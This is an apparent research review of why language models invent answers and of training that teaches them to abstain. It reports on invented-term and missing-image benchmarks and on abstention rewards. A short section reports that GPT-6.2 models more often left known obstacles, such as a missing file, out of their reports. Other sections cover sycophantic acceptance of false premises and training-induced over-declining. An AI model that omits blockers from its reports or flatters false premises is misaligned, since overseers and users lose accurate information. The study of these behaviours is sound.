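Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, traced a signal that a model is inventing an answer back to base models. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question from six instruction-tuned models. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong without declining. A classifier then selected neurons, generally less than 0.1% of the total, whose activity during the answer predicted that the answer was wrong.

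The classifier also worked on questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap". Its accuracy was between 72% and 97% for five of the models, but only 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing. A classifier using randomly chosen neurons reached 81% in one of the Mistral models, so part of what the original classifier detected there must have been detectable almost anywhere in the network.

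These neurons seem to have more to do with going along with the user than with unfamiliarity. When Gao and colleagues amplified them, the models generally accepted more false premises, such as that cats have feathers. The models also gave in more often to users who disputed correct answers and complied more often with harmful requests.

Classifiers trained on the instruction-tuned models also achieved above-chance AUROC on all six base models. Fine-tuning had changed these neurons' weights less than most others. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons come from pretraining, which seems right, but fine-tuning may still have changed their influence. They used AUROC because it ignores shifts in activity levels, which are often considerable during fine-tuning. A stronger signal from the same neurons could therefore make a model more compliant without showing up in their comparison.

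*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The attention heads that retrieve the answer were almost the same in both, and the instruction-tuned model could retrieve the right answer as well as the base model. But the ten strongest heads that carry an opinion stated in the prompt had more than twice as much effect after fine-tuning (0.116 against 0.051). A false premise could gain influence in the same way, although the experiment used stated answers, not nonsense questions.

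*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the internal distinction Llama 3.1 8B makes between true and false statements changed little with fine-tuning. A probe trained on the base version to tell true statements from false ones averaged 93.2% accuracy on the instruction-tuned version across six sets of statements, compared with 92.7% for a probe trained on the instruction-tuned version itself.

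Refusal of harmful requests was different. Du and colleagues extracted a "refusal direction" from each version of the model and tested each direction on the instruction-tuned version. They removed the direction while the model handled 100 harmful requests, then added it for 100 harmless ones.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
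|---|---|---|
| No change made | 98% | 0% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect, so fine-tuning had largely created a new mechanism for refusal. By contrast, Ferrando and colleagues found that directions from the base model did control whether the chat model declined. But the two experiments concern different kinds of refusal, and when a model declines because it doesn't know an answer, it can do so without the mechanism it uses to refuse dangerous requests.

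Du and colleagues also tried to explain why fine-tuned models are more confident. They examined entropy neurons, which affect next-token probabilities much as temperature does. These neurons were largely the same before and after fine-tuning, so something else must cause the extra confidence.

The SFT model was the Tülu 3 checkpoint, while the final model was Meta's own, separately trained version. The difference between 36% and 1% in the table could therefore come from Meta's different SFT examples rather than from preference training.

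*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that in two Qwen models, SFT replaced many of the base model's internal features with new ones, while reinforcement learning kept most of the original features and made smaller adjustments. The study didn't test unfamiliar input, but if the same pattern holds there, SFT is more likely to create or break the connection between an unfamiliar name and a refusal, and reinforcement learning is more likely to change how strongly that connection affects the reply.

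## What current models do with invented terms, incoherent questions and missing images

The largest recent tests of degenerate input cover only fine-tuned models, so they show how much these models differ from one another but not what fine-tuning did to them. The differences are still evidence that preference fine-tuning doesn't always make models accept nonsense, since nearly all chat models go through some form of it and some reliably reject nonsense.

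### Invented terms

PhantomBench contains 62,411 invented concepts: 36,901 terms and 25,510 names of events, creative works and places. Jung and Gonen made each term by replacing half the words of a real one, sometimes with blends such as "entermolecule". They made the names by attaching a rarer phrase to a common pattern from the same category, as in "Battle for Wagner" for a battle and "Methods in Intelligent Human" for a conference.

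They searched their text collection for each concept in four capitalization styles before accepting it as nonexistent. Two fluent English speakers then rated how plausible and how specific the inventions seemed. The invented terms scored about as well as rare real ones. The invented names were as plausible as real ones but less specific. Nearly half of all the concepts came from a single medical dataset, so the overall results probably depend heavily on how models handle medical vocabulary.

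The main test used six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the model abstained in each reply. On a sample of 120 replies, it agreed with human judges about as well as they agreed with each other. Gemma 3 12B failed to abstain 73.3% of the time, Mistral 7B 33.9%, Qwen 2.5 7B 9.1% and Llama 3.1 8B 7.3%. The average failure rate across the six models was 16.2% for questions about whether a concept exists and 33.4% for questions about what it means.

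Jung and Gonen also tested more models on a smaller set. The table gives the share of replies about invented terms that didn't abstain.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7% | 28% | 5% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
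| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |

Jung and Gonen suggest that models invent more when a question assumes the concept exists, and that questions about meaning allow a wider range of plausible answers. The first point can't be the whole explanation, because a question about when a term originated also assumes the concept exists, and Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever invented a date. A model can also guess a term's meaning from its parts, as a reader might with "levamisole dermatitis", but the parts don't indicate when it originated.

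Gemma 3 12B defined 87% of the invented terms, while the older and smaller Gemma 2 9B defined 28%. Yet on KGHaluBench, Gemma 2 9B hardly ever declined to answer. How often a model answers can therefore vary widely between tests, which is a good reason not to judge a training method by a single benchmark.

Bigger models didn't consistently abstain more often. Averaged over terms, names and the four questions in the table, Qwen 3 failed to abstain 21.4% of the time with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.0% with 14 billion and 18.3% with 32 billion. In the Llama 3 family, the failure rate rose from 8.2% with 8 billion parameters to 21.7% with 70 billion.

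Reasoning models invented more than most other models, although Jung and Gonen didn't compare them with matching models without reasoning training. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS 20B, whose share of invented places fell from 73% at low effort to 44% at medium effort. But at medium and high effort the model often hit its length limit before it finished, and the figures include only finished replies. Some of the improvement could therefore come from which questions it finished.

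The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is between general models and versions trained further for medicine or law. On medical terms, Gemma 3 4B failed to abstain 90.1% of the time, and its medical version, MedGemma, 47.2%. Mistral 7B's rate instead rose from 66.8% to 76.0% in a medical version, and its rate on legal terms rose from 63.8% to 89.7% in a legal version. Further training can evidently change the rate a lot in either direction, but these pairs don't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning.

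### What counts as abstaining

PhantomBench's judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, so the rates don't measure how confident the inventions sound. Jung and Gonen also sorted the abstentions into types. In one type, the model broke the concept into parts and guessed from them. In another, it declined to give a detail such as a date but still treated the concept as real. So a reply can count as an abstention and still leave the user with a wrong impression.

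Some abstentions also contained inventions. A reply might correctly say that a disease doesn't exist but also make a false statement about a real one. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related concepts. They checked these claims on the web and found something false or nonexistent in 11 of the 23 replies. That is 17.2% of the 64, although with so few replies the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 28%.

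A low rate can also come from general caution. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most on invented concepts, but they also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare real concepts, but only at 0.322 with abstention on common ones. The models seem to treat invented terms much like rare real ones.

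People who use a commercial chatbot may see fewer made-up answers than these rates imply. Jung and Gonen noticed that current versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude often search the web first, find nothing and then abstain. Searching helps less with rare real terms, which may return a few results, and it can't help where a hospital or government agency doesn't allow web access.

### Incoherent questions

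The questions in BullshitBench, by contrast, use real words. *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"* cites a request to explain "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in databases, though "pyloric" refers to the lower end of the stomach. Peter Gostev, who created the benchmark, used 13 such techniques to write its 100 questions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense, and the final score is the mean of their grades. According to Arena, the three models agree roughly 80% of the time. Arena tested 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and the share of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%.

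| Developer | Highest clear-pushback rate reported | A lower result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 91% | Claude Opus 4.1, 43% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5, 78% | – |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 with several agents, 67% | Grok 4.20 with one agent, 56% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, 48% | GPT-4o-mini, 2% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 48% | Gemma 3 27B, 3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2, 13% | – |
| Mistral | Mistral Large, 2% | – |

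Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the top score and is also one of the three judges. Its role as a judge is unlikely to explain its lead, because it has only a third of the vote and the other two judges come from developers whose own models did much worse.

Much of the improvement is recent. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time. Claude Opus 4.1 pushed back clearly on 43% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 91%. Arena says OpenAI and Google have not improved much, but this slightly understates OpenAI's progress, since its rate rose from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4. Google's rate rose from 15% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% with Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

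More reasoning made clear pushback less common in most model families outside Anthropic. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that reasoning models abstained less on AbstentionBench. Arena suggests that reasoning training may teach models to solve whatever problem they receive, so extra effort goes into building an answer rather than checking the question. Larger models tended to score higher, unlike in PhantomBench, but there were big exceptions. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and scored 13%, while Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion and scored 78%.

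### Detection or bluntness

*BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* argues that the benchmark measures both whether a model notices the nonsense and whether it then bluntly refuses to engage. As evidence, it reports a correlation above 0.95 between a model's score and how closely the model agrees with any of the top scorers.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. If agreement means earning the same grade on the same question, it must rise with the score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pushed back clearly on about 91 questions, so a model that pushed back clearly on 48 must share at least 39 of those with it, while a model that did so on two can share at most two. The correlation would therefore be high even if style had no effect.

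The grades make the criticism more convincing, because a model that politely flags a problem and then tries to help loses most of the credit for noticing it. In May 2026, the *BullshitBench v2* changelog listed GPT-5.5's chat version with 34 cases of clear pushback, 39 of partial recognition and 27 of accepted nonsense. The model raised some objection to 73 of the 100 questions, but its headline score would be 34%, lower than GPT-5.4's best result.

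An example from a 2026 talk by Gostev, as summarized by AI Engineer, shows the reason for grading this way. Asked about using some statistics as a measurement, Claude Sonnet rejected the question as meaningless. Gemini also objected, but then called the same statistics strong proxies for engineering culture and code quality. A reader who skipped the objection would believe the premise.

Accepted nonsense is the closest BullshitBench comes to measuring confident confabulation, and partial recognition is closer to hedged invention. Both failures matter for whether fine-tuned models invent with less sign of doubt. Two models with the same clear-pushback rate could differ greatly in how often they give a warning, so the three grades are more useful here than the ranking. The result also depends on the questions. On the benchmark's first version, which had 55 questions from general subjects, GPT-5.5's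 chat version accepted the nonsense in 27, almost half.

Mistral Large and GPT-4o-mini pushed back on 2% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 91%, although all three are finished chat models. This gap between developers is too large for style alone to explain. Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense. The gap counts against the idea that preference training inevitably makes models answer nonsense as if it made sense, but developers haven't published enough about their training data to show what caused the gap.

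Leading models also differ widely in how often they guess on factual questions that do have answers. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures the share of questions on which a model guessed when it couldn't answer correctly. In fall 2026, that share ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Images that were never attached

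A question about a missing image should be easier to reject than one about pyloric resonance, because noticing that an image is missing takes no expert knowledge. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories, and sent them to models without the images. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". With no other instructions, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details over 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions common in tests of image models, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

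Newer versions sometimes invented answers more often than older ones. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from nonexistent medical images, diseases outnumbered normal findings and replies without a diagnosis. Melanoma, carcinoma and a severe type of heart attack were among the most common diagnoses. Someone whose photo of a mole failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis.

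Many of these inventions lead to correct answers, which makes them harder to catch. Asadi and colleagues divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, and the average across four models and six benchmarks was 70% to 80%. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 43.8% right without the images and 61.5% right with them, a ratio of 71%. Part of that is luck, since random guessing among MicroVQA's five options would get 20% right, a ratio of 33%. The rest must come from clues in the questions or from benchmark questions that leaked into the training data.

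To show how much a model can infer from such clues, the researchers trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On questions held back from training, it beat the leading image models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. Out of 30 categories in one benchmark, it did better without the warning in 23, better with it in five and equally well in two. They suspect that a model works differently when it acts as if an image exists, using hidden patterns that it doesn't use when it has been told to guess. They acknowledge that this is an inference, because they didn't examine the model's internals.

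Whatever the mechanism, the experiment suggests that pretending to see a missing image can lead to more right answers than admitting that it is missing. If so, training that rewards only right answers could strengthen the pretense, even without a human preference for confident answers.

### An explanation that doesn't need preferences

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to how developers teach models to use images in the first place. A model receives an image *V* and a question *Q*, and training lowers its cross-entropy loss on the answer *A*. The best possible model reaches an average loss of H(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty that remains about the answer once both the question and the image are known. The best model that ignores the image reaches H(*A* | *Q*). The gap between them is the conditional mutual information:

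I(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

This is the amount of information the image adds to the question. Suppose every question is yes-or-no and the image always determines the answer. If half the answers are "yes", a model that ignores the images has an extra loss of 1 bit per question. If 90% are "yes", the extra loss is 0.47 bits, and if 99% are, it is 0.08 bits. So when the answer is easy to guess from the question alone, training hardly penalizes a model for ignoring the image.

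How often this happens depends on the subject. In Ahmed and colleagues' data, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions. But the gain in accuracy from adding the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten subject areas. A model that ignored images would be much less accurate in the areas with the largest gains.

A second argument deals with images that aren't there. If the training data never contain a question with its image missing, then the loss doesn't depend on what the model does in that situation. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap with the images that usually accompany such a question:

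*p*(*a* | *q*, no image) = ∫ *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*) *p̂*(*v* | *q*) d*v*

Here *p̂*(*v* | *q*) is the probability the model assigns to image *v* given the question *q*. If one kind of image is much more likely than the others, the model answers roughly as if it had been given an image of that kind. Medical images tend to enter datasets because they show something noteworthy, which would explain why models so often report disease when the image is missing.

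The equation assumes something about model behavior that the training loss doesn't imply. The loss doesn't cover missing images, so a model that declines to answer without the image would fit it equally well. The support for this explanation therefore comes mostly from experiments.

### Fine-tuning with and without bad images

Ahmed and colleagues paired each question with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same subject area and a wrong image from a different one. A black image gives the model as little to describe as a missing image does, though the two aren't quite the same. They then fine-tuned copies of the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of these pairs. The middle column shows how often each copy answered as if a black or wrong image supported the question, and the last column shows how often it wrongly declined to answer about a correct image.

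| Training examples | Answered as if a bad image were valid | Declined a valid image |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Correct images | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Correct and black images | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| Correct, black and both kinds of wrong image | 6.1% | 22.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning on correct images, without any preference data, more than doubled the rate of unsupported answers. Models may therefore describe missing images because their training never included such cases, rather than because of reward models and human raters. If so, the problem should appear before the preference stage, and developers should add examples with missing images to the training data. If reward models and raters are the cause, the problem should appear or grow at the preference stage, and developers should fix the rewards.

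The preference explanation also looks weaker for missing images than for invented terms. A rater who sees that there is no image has little reason to choose a detailed description of one, and a reply can say the image is missing without the hedges that reward models penalize.

But the jump to 96.4% may partly reflect a change in format, since a model that has learned to answer in a word or two has little room to object. When Ahmed and colleagues instructed the original model to answer directly, its rate rose from 44.7% to 89.9% without any training. Fine-tuning seems to have had a similar effect on style. When asked what type of drink an image showed, the original model wrote a sentence about three bottles of beer, while a copy that had gone through the full training wrote just "beer".

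The original model had also been through its developer's fine-tuning, and it objected to more than half of the bad images before Ahmed and colleagues changed anything. They didn't test a preference stage, so their experiment doesn't show whether one would worsen the problem or reduce it. It does show that a model can come to describe nonexistent images without one.

### Teaching a model to notice

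The remedy, called TIDE, has two stages. In the first, the model learns to match each question with its correct image rather than with other images. The theory behind this uses the "advantage" that an image gives to the right answer:

*advantage*(*v*) = log *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*) − log *p*(*a* | *q*, no image)

The correct image *v*₀ competes with *K* − 1 wrong ones:

Loss = −log [exp(*advantage*(*v*₀)) / Σ exp(*advantage*(*v_k*))]

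A model that ignores images gives all *K* images the same advantage, so its loss is log *K*, or about 1.61 with five images. A model that uses them can get a lower loss. Ahmed and colleagues prove that, if the images carry some information about the answers, a model that ignores them is no longer optimal when this loss is added to the usual one.

However, they didn't use this loss in the final method. When they tried it, the model made things up almost as often as before. The proof doesn't cover the version they adopted, which compares the model's internal representations of the question and the images without using the answer.

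The second stage is plain supervised fine-tuning on all four kinds of pair, with an ordinary answer as the target for the correct image and a refusal as the target for the other three. This stage produces most of the improvement. With the first stage alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate on the main test rose from 45.0% to 72.6%. In a smaller test, the second stage alone brought the rate to 6.1%, about the same as one of the runs that used both stages (6.0%).

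The two stages together reduced unsupported answers from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1% across ten models, with repeated runs for three of them. The averages below are from four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image | Unsupported answers before | Unsupported answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different subject area | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same subject area | 37.5% | 24.4% |

The model learned to recognize a blank image almost perfectly but still often accepted the wrong chest X-ray. This makes sense, since noticing a wrong X-ray requires comparing the details of the question with those of the image. The absolute rates are probably all too high, because people who checked a sample agreed with only about 60% of the cases that the AI judge had counted as unsupported answers. The ranking of the versions they checked stayed the same.

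Training also made the Qwen model unnecessarily cautious. On average, it declined to answer for about 14.8% of the correct images, compared with 2.6% before training, and the figure varied from 3.5% to 25.0% between runs that differed only in their random seed. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, cut unsupported answers to 2.9% but declined 44.3% of the valid questions. Instructing the original Qwen model to abstain when necessary reduced unsupported answers to 7.0% but made it decline 38.0% of the valid questions.

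The training examples also had to match the problem closely. Training on black images stopped the model from inventing details about them, but it still answered 91.6% of the questions about wrong images. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images barely helped it refuse questions about bad images. These results fit Kang and colleagues' account of unfamiliar questions. A developer who wants a model to reject missing images, invented diseases and incoherent questions may therefore need examples of each.

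### A missing file in the middle of a task

A model working as an agent may discover that something is missing and not tell the user. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception".

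*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a summary from the system card that calls these "known obstacles". The model has therefore encountered the gap and left it out of its report, whereas a model that misreads a token or imagines an X-ray may have no usable sign that anything is wrong. This resembles the behavior of the reasoning models that noted a missing ladder length several times and still gave a definite answer.

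The comparison covers two releases of finished models, so it can't show which part of training made the omissions more common. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so the models can report such obstacles when instructed to.

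## Training and grading that reward admitting ignorance

Training, like the extra instructions in Codex, can change how often a model admits that it can't answer, and experiments that do this can help identify the cause of confabulation. If two copies of a model differ only in what their training rewarded, and one invents answers far more often, the difference in reward must be the cause. Leng and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they corrected a reward model's bias toward high confidence. Other researchers have rewarded abstention directly.

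### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, as in ordinary RLVR, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know".

Taking points away for errors changes this. If an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the average score for an answer with probability *p* of being right is:

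*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, an error costs 3 points and the average score is 4*p* − 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.)

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so the tests can favor guessing even if nobody intends it. This explanation competes with the one about human preferences, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

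The argument applies only indirectly to degenerate input. No definition of entermolecule chemistry can be right, so under ordinary grading a definition scores zero, the same as abstaining. A model could still learn to guess from ordinary questions, where guesses are sometimes right, and carry the habit over to degenerate input. Any penalty for errors would make abstaining strictly better than making up a definition.

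In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of grading on four leading models, using 4,326 factual questions. To reduce errors, they had the model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. But under scoring that subtracted a point for each error, the model's average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

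Stating the scoring rule in the question also helped, without any training. With a one-point penalty for errors, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero even with the rule stated, so they would have done better by never answering. Moon found the same weakness in smaller models.

### Changing only the reward

These experiments changed the grading and the prompt, but not the models. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the reward during training. They trained two finished chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. Their algorithm samples a group of replies to each question, has another language model grade them, and reinforces the replies that score above the group's average.

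The two-way version of the reward gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The three-way version differed only in giving 0 for abstaining. When a group of replies contains only wrong answers and abstentions, every reply gets −1 under the two-way reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. Under the three-way reward, the abstentions score above the group's average and become more likely.

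If a share *p* of the group is right and nearly all the rest is wrong, the average under the three-way reward is about 2*p* − 1. An abstention beats that average only when *p* is below one half. Kalai and colleagues' formula gives the same threshold for a one-point penalty.

Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, an older method based on SFT (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023). In the original version, researchers ask the model each training question, then fine-tune it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. Wei and colleagues instead made "I don't know" the target for any question the model got wrong in all 256 attempts.

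The table gives averages over four sets of questions, which the models answered without looking anything up.

| Version | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
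| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 21.8% | 62.5% | 15.7% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Changing the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 cut Llama's wrong answers by about two-thirds and Qwen's by more than four-fifths. It also lowered the share of right answers by 5.7 percentage points for Llama and 10 for Qwen. This is strong evidence that the reward affects how often a model invents answers.

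It doesn't show that human preferences are to blame. The Llama model still abstained on 15% of the questions after DPO. Training that rewarded only accuracy then eliminated those abstentions. Further RLHF had no consistent effect. It slightly raised both models' rates of wrong answers in the table but slightly lowered them when the models could consult retrieved documents.

Preference methods can also teach abstention, though less reliably. With retrieved documents, Llama answered 54.1% of the questions wrongly before training and 51.1% after DPO. When Wei and colleagues repeated DPO with fresh preference data each time, the rate fell to 31.7% in the third round but rose to 42.8% in the fourth. The three-way reward lowered it to 18.8%.

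They also tried other rewards for abstaining. If the reward is *a*, answering has the higher expected reward when 2*p* − 1 > *a*, or *p* > (1 + *a*)/2. These results are for Llama on CRAG, with retrieved documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right above which answering pays | Abstained | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 60.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 57.7% |
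| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5% |

Wrong answers became rarer at every step. The first step reduced wrong answers by 12.6 points and right answers by only 2.6, while the last step reduced right answers more than wrong ones.

On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method got right, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the two-way reward answered wrongly nearly every time. The three-way model still attempted nearly all grade-school math problems, which were not in the training data. It abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. R-Tuning abstained on 91.3%, although the original model could solve 83% of the problems.

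The choice of grader also matters. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule-based checker instead of a language model to grade the replies, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the CRAG questions and got none right. A checker that rejects right answers because of their wording would have this effect, since the model would rarely be rewarded for answering.

### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

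"I don't know" is a poor reply when a user asks about an X-ray they forgot to attach. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) therefore also rewarded a model for identifying what was missing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on 4,600 worked examples based on AbstentionBench, then used reinforcement learning on math problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

| Reply | Reward if the question is answerable | Reward if it is unanswerable |
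|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the problem correctly identified | −1 | 1 |

A small language model judged whether the explanation matched a reference. Every reply could also earn a point for correct formatting.

On the main test, the model abstained on 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly identified the problem in 55.1%. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, while the share it wrongly declined rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. But a copy trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5% accuracy and declined just 0.5% of the answerable ones. Compared with that copy, learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

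The original model's 9.4% also makes the improvement look larger than it was. When Liang and colleagues put five examples in the prompt, one of them an unanswerable question, the original model abstained on 59.2% of the unanswerable questions. Training still improved its explanations, since it identified the problem in 44.4% of cases with the examples and 55.1% after training.

The penalty for wrongly abstaining had a large effect. Without it, the trained model abstained on 82.4% of the unanswerable questions but also on 36.2% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy was 46.1%. The reward for abstaining on unanswerable questions was the same in both versions, so a developer can't use that reward alone to predict how cautious a model will become.

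This reward differs from Wei and colleagues'. It trains a model to spot faulty questions, but not to admit its own ignorance. On an answerable question, a wrong answer carries no penalty and "I don't know" loses a point, so a model that recognizes a question as answerable should guess even if it has no idea. If its guesses would never be right, abstaining raises its expected score only when the question is more than 77% likely to be unanswerable, or more than 50% likely if the model can also identify the problem.

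That difference matters for invented terms, which Jung and Gonen found models treat much like rare real ones. A model that takes "entermolecule chemistry" for an obscure but real field would earn more by making up a definition under Liang and colleagues' reward, but more by abstaining under Wei and colleagues' reward.

### Training for accuracy and abstaining afterward

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use other software to withhold doubtful answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with abstention training by measuring coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

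By these measures, R-Tuning made the Llama model answer far fewer questions without making its answers any more reliable. The original model answered 85.2% of the questions and got 53.1% of all questions wrong, so its risk was 53.1/85.2, or 62%. After R-Tuning, its coverage was 53.4% and its risk was 63%. With the three-way reward, coverage was about the same, at 51.5%, but risk was much lower, though still 40%.

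A model can lower its risk just by answering fewer questions, so a fair comparison has to hold coverage constant. At coverage *c*, Zhang and colleagues break risk down as follows:

risk = *r*₀/*c* − *G*_ans − [(1 − *c*)/*c*] × *G*_dis

*r*₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. *G*_ans is the number of answers training corrected, minus the number it turned from right to wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*_dis is the share of declined questions the original model would have gotten wrong.

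Suppose a model originally gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. A new version declines 30 questions, of which the original would have gotten 24 wrong, and makes a net 5 fewer errors on the other 70. That leaves 50 − 24 − 5 = 21 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 30%. The improvement came from both better answers and better choices about when to decline.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the three-way reward with filtering the original model's answers, using three models and three sets of factual questions. When the filter used ordinary token probabilities, 59.5% of the answers it withheld were wrong. This rose to 84.6% when it used semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers. The model trained with the three-way reward scored almost the same, at 84.3%, and its remaining advantage came from better answers rather than better decisions about when to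 decline.

Their own method, TAPS, trains the model only for accuracy, with the two-way reward that eliminated abstention in Wei and colleagues' experiment. A separate program then estimates the confidence of each answer, using either semantic entropy or a probe that reads the model's activations, and withholds answers below a threshold. The table compares average risk at the coverage of each trained model.

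| Method | Risk of the trained model | Original model, filtered by semantic entropy | Original model, filtered by probe | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| Three-way reward | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning did worse than filtering the original model's answers. The three-way reward did better than filtering and about as well as TAPS. Across three settings of the abstention reward, TAPS with a probe had lower risk than the three-way reward in 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 points. All the advantage came from the reasoning model Qwen3 8B. On the two ordinary chat models, TAPS did slightly worse on average.

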